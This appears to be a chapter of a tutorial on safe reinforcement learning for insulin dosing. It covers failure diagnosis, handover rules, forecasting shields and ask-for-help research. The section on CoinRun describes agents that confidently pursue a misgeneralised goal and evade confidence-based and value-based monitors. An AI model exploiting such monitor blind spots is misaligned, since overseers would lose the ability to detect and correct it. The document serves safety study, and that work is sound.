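The table links common test results to their likely causes. Several causes can produce the same result, so the last column gives a check that helps tell them apart.

| What the tester sees | Likely cause | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor scores on the training contexts as well as new ones | The method hasn't learned from the mixture of contexts, or the data are too poor | Train and test on a single context. If that works, the code is probably sound. |
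| Good scores on the training contexts, poor scores on new ones of the same kind | Too few training contexts | Add contexts while keeping the total amount of data the same |
| A close match to the recorded actions of held-out patients, but poor results when the policy acts | Policy-induced shift, or a habit of repeating the previous action | Compare the policy's actions with the trusted policy's in the states the policy itself reaches |
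| A clone beats offline reinforcement learning on new contexts | Pooled data from contexts that the records don't identify, or uneven pessimism | Label the contexts and estimate values separately in each |
| The clone does worse than the trusted policy, even on familiar contexts | The trusted policy uses information that the records leave out | Ask the clinician what she looked at, and add it to the state |
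| The online learner also fails on new contexts | The new contexts differ too much from the training ones, or the agent can't observe what distinguishes them | See whether the trusted policy copes, and what it observes |
| The action changes when an irrelevant feature changes | The data or the pessimism breaks a symmetry | Add a consistency loss and repeat the test |
| A good average, but a few contexts far below the trusted policy | A rare group in the data, or one that is missing | List the worst contexts and look for what they share |
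| Skilled behaviour aimed at the wrong result | A cue that tracked the goal only in training | Separate the cue from the goal and change nothing else |
| Failure only when the sensor readings change | Reliance on a reading that no longer means the same thing | Give the policy the true values and see whether it recovers |
| The learned policy beats the trusted one only on some kinds of shift | Overfitting to the training conditions, or a badly adjusted trusted policy | Adjust the trusted policy properly, then compare again on every kind of shift |
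| Very different results from one training run to the next | Unstable training | Repeat the training with more random seeds and report the worst run |

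## Handing control back when the situation is unfamiliar

Tests on new patients reveal only the failures that someone thought to test for, so once the controller is in use, the clinic also needs a rule that detects unfamiliar or dangerous situations and passes the decision to something safer. SafeDAgger predicted when the clone's action would differ from the expert's, and the pessimistic Bayesian imitator asked the clinician when its candidate models predicted different actions.

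### What a handover rule needs

A handover rule uses a signal, a number that the system computes before every dose. The signal that takes the least computation is the controller's own action probabilities. If the controller gives one dose a probability of 0.95, the situation probably resembles its training, but if it gives three doses a probability of one third each, the situation may be unfamiliar. A *novelty detector*, also called an out-of-distribution detector, scores how far the state lies from the training states. The system can also forecast the patient's glucose under each dose and treat a predicted low as the alarm. Only the forecast measures harm directly, since action probabilities and novelty scores measure unfamiliarity and many unfamiliar meals are harmless.

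The clinic must also choose who or what takes over. A written dosing rule is available at any hour, but only a clinician can examine the patient, and she may not answer in time. The system can also leave the controller in charge and steer it away from doses that look dangerous, which is called *shielding*. With any of these options, someone has to decide when the controller regains full control.

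Finally, calls for help use the expert's time. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by subtracting a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step each time the expert acts. Suppose the clinician earns 3 points per meal and α is 0.2, so each call subtracts 0.6 points. If the controller calls at 10% of meals, it loses an average of 0.06 points per meal, and the calls are worthwhile only if they raise the average score before the deduction by more than that. The paper scores every method over a range of α because an expert's time is worth more in some places than in others.

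### Setting the threshold from training data

Suppose the signal is the controller's highest dose probability, and the controller calls when it falls below a threshold. The clinic can set the threshold like this:

1. Run the finished controller on patients of the training kind whom it didn't train on, and record the signal at every meal.
2. Sort the values and take several percentiles as candidate thresholds. With 1,000 meals, the 5th percentile is the 50th lowest value, for example 0.62.
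3. For each candidate, run the controller with its fallback, and record the average score and the share of meals handed over.
4. Repeat step 3 on patients altered in a known way, such as with higher insulin sensitivity.
5. Choose the threshold with the best score after subtracting the cost of the calls.
6. Compare it with a rule that hands over the same share of meals at random. If the random rule does as well, the signal is useless.

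Setting the alarm threshold at a percentile determines only how often the alarm sounds on familiar patients. At the 5th percentile, it sounds about 500 times in 10,000 meals. If ten of the 10,000 meals are dangerous and the alarm catches eight of them, the clinician approves more than sixty harmless doses for every dangerous one she blocks, and she may well stop reviewing them carefully.

Step 3 takes a lot of the clinician's time, so Danesh and colleagues replace her with a simulation. They train a weakened copy of the controller on only a few tasks, so that it performs badly on the full training set, and have the finished controller act as the expert. They then test every tenth percentile on the training tasks. The weakened copy should do about as badly in the old environment as the finished controller will in the new one, so the method requires a rough estimate of how badly that will be.

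### A shield for insulin doses

Kwon and colleagues found that eight safe-learning algorithms often broke their limits on unseen patients, and they also tested a shield as a remedy. They covered three types of treatment (type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, and type 2 with and without one) and three age groups. For each combination, they trained on one simulated patient, one day at a time, then tested on nine other patients for seven days.

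The targets were glucose in range more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on average on the training patients, but none did on the new patients. Those seven lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range.

The shield leaves the trained policy unchanged and checks its doses as the patient goes along:

1. Below 60 mg/dL, it gives rescue carbohydrates, such as 15 grams, and blocks all insulin. This step uses no forecast.
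2. From 60 to 80, it leaves the decision to the policy, because small forecasting errors in this band caused repeated and unnecessary corrections.
3. At 80 or above, a learned model forecasts glucose for each of the policy's most probable doses, combined with every available meal size.
4. The shield lowers the probability of any combination whose forecast drops below 80 or rises above a limit set somewhat under 180.

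In step 2, a patient with a reading of 65 already has low blood sugar, and the policy making the decision has just failed to meet its safety targets on new patients.

Step 4 discourages a dose without forbidding it. Suppose the policy gives a dangerous large dose 80% of the time and a medium dose 20% of the time, and the shield subtracts 3 from the logarithm of the large dose's probability. After rescaling, the patient still gets the large dose 17% of the time. If the policy had given the large dose 99% of the time, the patient would still get it 83% of the time, so this kind of shield can do little to correct a policy that is confidently wrong.

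The table gives the average time in range over all groups for five of the algorithms, and the change in percentage points when the shield was added on new patients. PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag are PPO and TRPO with an adjustable penalty for safety violations, and CPO is constrained policy optimisation.

| Algorithm | Training patients | New patients, no shield | Shield: type 1 | Shield: type 2, pump | Shield: type 2, no pump |
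| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

The 13–14% gains in time in range that Kwon and colleagues report in their summary are for type 2 patients with a pump, where shielding raised time in range to 95% with CPO and 93% with PPO-Lag. In the other settings, the same two algorithms gained 4 to 8 points. In patients without a pump, shielding raised time in range but also made glucose swing more widely for three of the eight algorithms, including PPO-Lag. The shield barely helped PCPO, which had failed even on its own training patients.

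Kwon and colleagues also tried a simpler shield with fixed limits on glucose and active insulin. It often made control worse than having no shield. It corrected high glucose so aggressively that glucose fell too low, which triggered a meal and then another high. The fixed-limit shield beat the forecasting shield only when the underlying policy was very poor.

### What the shield assumes about the new patient

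The shield's guarantee concerns low glucose. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than ε up to the forecasting horizon. If the shield allows only doses whose forecast stays above 70 + ε, real glucose stays above 70 over that horizon with probability at least 1 − α. The limit of 80 corresponds to ε = 10.

The theorem's guarantee now depends on the forecasting model rather than the policy, and it covers new patients only if the model's errors on them are also within 10 mg/dL. In tests on simulated data, the typical error (root mean square) was 4.4 mg/dL over two hours, which leaves a reasonable margin. But those tests used further days of data from the same simulated age groups, and a real patient's body may not follow the simulator's equations. The probability also applies to each decision separately, so with α = 1%, the chance of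 at least one low in 100 independent decisions could be as high as 63%.

The model adapts to each patient by mixing several learned patterns of glucose change. Suppose glucose falls by 20 mg/dL after a certain dose in one pattern and by 60 in another. If a patient's glucose fell by 50, a mix of one quarter of the first pattern and three quarters of the second fits him. The model finds these weights from his recent readings. The shield therefore assumes that whatever is unusual about a patient shows up in his recent history, that a mix of known patterns can describe it, and that it will persist for the next few hours. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unreported meal or sudden stress can make the forecast wrong.

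It also needs some readings from the patient before it can adapt to him. During the first days, when he is least familiar, the clinic needs another safeguard, such as having the clinician set the dose.

### Capable agents with the wrong goal

Forecasting harm helps when the designers know what harm looks like. If the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, the designers may have to rely on signs that the situation is unfamiliar, and these work poorly because the agent still acts confidently.

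Langosco and colleagues define *goal misgeneralisation* as occurring when an agent earns little reward in a new environment and its behaviour there is easier to explain as pursuing some goal than as following a fixed, purposeless routine. An agent that gets stuck against a wall meets only the first condition.

The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin meet both conditions. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agents still headed to the far right after the researchers moved the coin.

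PPO trains two networks, one that chooses actions and one that estimates values. On 950 images from different stages of levels, the value network gave high values near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the end wall was made permeable, the value network still gave its highest values just before the wall, but in all 114 episodes where the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. The two networks had learned different wrong goals, so a monitor that used only the value estimates would have mispredicted what the agent was about to do.

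Randomly placing the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A clinic could similarly reduce reliance on the hour-of-day cue from the first section by adding a few night-shift workers to its training data. But somebody has to suspect the cue beforehand, and a little variation isn't always enough. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, the researchers placed the cheese randomly within a region in one corner, and the agent kept relying on the location until that region was quite large.

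### Asking for help in CoinRun

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an agent could avoid the failure by asking for help. They trained one PPO agent on levels with the coin at the end and a second, which acted as the supervisor, on levels with randomly placed coins. They then ran the first agent on the levels with moved coins, using 1,000 random seeds per experiment, and let it request an action from the supervisor at any step.

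They compared these signals:

- Five came from the agent's action probabilities, such as the highest probability, the probability of the chosen action, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread.
- Two came from a novelty detector called Deep SVDD. It learns to map training observations into as small a sphere as possible, and scores new observations by their distance from the centre. One version used the game image and the other used the agent's internal features, taken from its second-to-last layer.

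Asking for help based on any of the seven signals worked better than never asking, even when the agent rarely asked. A simpler baseline asked at random with a fixed probability. At the same rate of asking, it clearly outperformed the five action-based signals and roughly matched the better novelty detector, which used the internal features.

The action-based signals usually prompted the agent to ask for help too late. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level. Instead, it mostly went past the coin and asked at the far wall, where the coin had always been in training. Asking at random brought in the supervisor from the start of the level, when there was still time to head for the coin.

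When Trinh and colleagues set the threshold at the pth training percentile, the agent asked for help at almost exactly p% of steps. This also suggests that moving the coin did not make the agent much less certain overall. Otherwise, it would have asked more often.

To test how much better a signal for asking for help could be, two further policies were trained to choose at each step whether the agent or the supervisor should act. They were trained directly on the levels with moved coins, which a real developer couldn't do. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the supervisor playing alone. The policy that saw the game image asked for help at 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The policy that saw only the agent's internal features asked at 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges,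 where there was often a coin.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. That would explain why the better novelty detector couldn't single it out, since the agent's training rewarded nothing that depended on noticing it. The evidence is strong but indirect. Langosco and colleagues had found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had a small influence. A clinic's alarm should therefore compute its own features from the raw records instead of taking them from the controller's network, because the controller may have learned to ignore the reading that has changed.

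### Nineteen more environments

Danesh and colleagues built YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), a larger test than the single game CoinRun. Its 19 environments are three sets of grid-world tasks, eleven video games and five robot-arm tasks. The agent masters the training tasks alone, without interacting with the expert, and then has to share control with the expert on different tasks. At each step, a coordination rule determines which of them acts, including when the agent takes control back. The researchers compared 23 ways of producing such a rule and evaluated more than 2,600 rules.

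No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, with the probability tuned in the simulation described above, was among the strongest methods. Signals based on action probabilities significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, whereas Trinh and colleagues had found the reverse in CoinRun. A clinic therefore can't rely on a signal's success elsewhere when choosing one.

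Danesh and colleagues then looked for the cause of the poor scores. Choosing the threshold with the real expert on the test tasks hardly improved most results. Using reinforcement learning to find a better rule on the test tasks substantially improved results in 10 of the 19 environments. The poor scores are thus mostly due to the form of the rule, since a threshold on a single number is too crude to capture when help is useful. In 15 environments, the learned rules also did better when they had access to the raw observation, which agrees with the CoinRun result.

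The benchmark has some favourable conditions. The experts are programs, most of them trained to mastery on the test tasks, and they answer instantly for a fixed penalty. The benchmark also omits environments where it wasn't possible to build a suitable weakened copy of the agent, and the tuning procedure worked poorly in many of those.

### How often an agent has to ask

Neither study addresses whether an agent could ever safely stop asking for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this question mathematically. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what she would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any harm that can't be repaired, and the agent never observes these probabilities. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the probabilities for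 the actions it takes. If the probability is 0.9999 for each meal, the product over 10,000 meals is only 0.37.

The agent's *regret* is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The goal is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question to approach zero as the number of steps grows.

"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that for any agent that asks its mentor for help on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero, there are environments where the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe, although the mentor never would. Suppose an agent chooses a patient's dose at each meal, and the patient's state is a number between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 narrow sections. In each section one of two doses is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the safe dose in one section gives no clue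 about the next. Over a million meals, the agent asks 1,000 questions, so at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored. In those sections it can only guess, and it gives the wrong dose at about 450,000 meals. If a wrong dose carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of getting through all the meals safely is about 1 in 77,000.

The proof works only if the mentor's rule can be arbitrarily complicated. If the rule comes from a class that is simple enough to learn, both the regret and the share of questions can approach zero. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations to which rules in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. It is 1 for rules of the form "give a correction dose above some glucose level", because any single reading can get either answer, but no such rule would correct a reading of 150 and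 not one of 250. For the regret and the share of questions to approach zero, the VC dimension must be finite, and the patients' states must not concentrate too heavily on a few exact values. If a stricter measure called the Littlestone dimension is finite, the states can instead arrive in any order.

The algorithm behind this result combines ordinary learning with a check for familiarity:

1. Keep a weight for each candidate rule, and lower it when the rule disagrees with one of the mentor's answers.
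2. Choose a rule at random in proportion to the weights, and see which dose it gives.
3. Find the most similar earlier state in which the mentor gave *that same dose*.
4. If that state is too far away, ask the mentor. Otherwise give the dose.
5. Ask at occasional random steps as well, so that the weights keep improving.

Suppose the mentor has answered "small" at 120 mg/dL, "medium" at 205 and "large" at 290, and the agent must ask for help when the nearest matching answer is more than 10 away. A new patient is at 212. If the chosen rule gives a medium dose, the nearest medium answer is 7 away and the agent gives the dose. If the rule gives a large dose, the nearest large answer is 78 away and the agent asks the mentor. A novelty detector that checked only the glucose reading would have allowed both doses, because 212 is close to 205.

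Learning limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the check limits how much harm each one can do. The agent tightens its distance limit when it has more steps ahead, so that the total risk falls even though it may make more mistakes.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents whose actions change which states they meet later. The agent gets a single run with no resets, some mistakes are permanent, and it has to earn reward as well as avoid disaster. They prove that its average reward per step approaches the mentor's while the fraction of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. The earlier result carries over because "catastrophe" can mean reaching a different kind of state from the one the mentor's action would have led to. An agent that almost never does this visits nearly the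 same states as the mentor and so collects nearly the same reward.

### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The most important assumption is *local generalisation*. If x and x′ are two states, then

| chance of avoiding catastrophe in x with the mentor's action for x − the same chance with her action for x′ | ≤ L × distance between x and x′

for some fixed number L. Copying what she did in a similar state is nearly as safe as asking her again. Without it, the researchers show that avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the mentor's rule is simple.

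Whether it holds depends on how similarity is measured. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry about the same cancer risk. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the measure would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know which description of states is suitable, but it must be able to compute exact distances under a suitable one. The 2025 paper compares this to having a perfect novelty detector, and no such detector exists. In CoinRun, a distance based on the agent's internal features could place a level with the coin in the middle very close to an ordinary level, and the agent then wouldn't ask for help.

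The theory also assumes that the agent observes everything relevant. If the records leave out insulin sensitivity, the distance between a sensitive patient and an ordinary one can be zero, and the agent will copy the ordinary patient's dose without asking the mentor. The agent must also know the class of rules that contains the mentor's rule, and that rule must stay fixed.

The number of questions grows quickly with the number of measurements that describe a state. In the 2025 result, the share of steps with a question shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n the number of measurements. Leaving out constants, this gives:

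| Measurements | Share of meals with a question, over a million meals | Meals needed to bring it down to 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 4 | 25% | 10²⁰ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The detailed dosing records in this example have four measurements. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that starting from existing records would reduce the number of questions.

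### When the fallback is unsafe too

All of these bounds compare the agent with its mentor, so if the mentor is dangerous in the new situation, an agent that matches her is equally dangerous. The experiments avoided this problem by giving the agent a supervisor who had trained in the new environment. Trusted policies usually lack that training. RL-AR's safe controller, for example, failed on patients who differed greatly from its model.

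Whether the fallback survives a change depends on what it observes. The table compares two fallbacks for the dosing controller:

| What has changed | Written dosing rule | Clinician with the patient in front of her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The main meal moves from evening to morning | Safe if it doses by carbohydrates | Safe |
| The patient is unusually sensitive to insulin | Gives him the ordinary dose, which is too large | Can start low if she learns of it in time |
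| An infection weakens insulin's effect | Gives too little | Can see that he is ill |
| The glucose sensor reads 40 mg/dL too high | Gives too much | Gives too much until she orders a blood test |

The faulty sensor also disables the shield's most dependable part, the rescue step at 60 mg/dL. That step uses no forecast, but the sensor would show a patient at 55 as 95, so the step wouldn't trigger. The controller, forecasting model, novelty detector and written rule can all fail together because they rely on the same sensor. A second measurement from another device would help this patient more than a better alarm.

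Even if the environment has not changed, a fallback that is safe in the states it normally encounters can be unsafe in the states where it takes over. If the controller has been giving large doses, the clinician may take over a patient with far more active insulin than she is used to. The clinic should therefore test the fallback starting from the states in which handovers actually happen.

Correctly detecting an unfamiliar situation also doesn't show how to respond to it. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (Zhao, 2026) studied a simulated walking robot that learns from images, and made its torso three or five times heavier. Distances in a learned representation could reveal the change. The paper also tested penalising unfamiliar plans, retraining the whole controller, adding one general correction and switching coarsely between corrections. Each of these either failed to improve the walking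 or made it worse with the original torso.

The successful method learns a separate small correction for each kind of change and adds it to the controller's action only when the system recognises that change. Over 30 seeds per condition, this improved the robot's results on both heavier torsos and preserved its performance on the normal one. The correction still helped when the robot met the same change later. Simple methods could distinguish normal episodes from changed ones but could not reliably distinguish one change from another, so a person had to select the correction. The robot also had to perform poorly with a heavier torso before it could learn the correction. In a clinic, the first patients with a new condition would likewise do poorly before the system learned to correct for it.

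Before relying on a handover, the clinic can test the fallback alone under every change it used to test the controller. Where the fallback does no better than the controller, handing over only adds delay, and the clinic needs a different fallback, such as a specialist or a hospital bed with regular blood tests. Plaut and colleagues similarly suggest that if no available mentor is almost always safe in some application, it may be better not to automate it.
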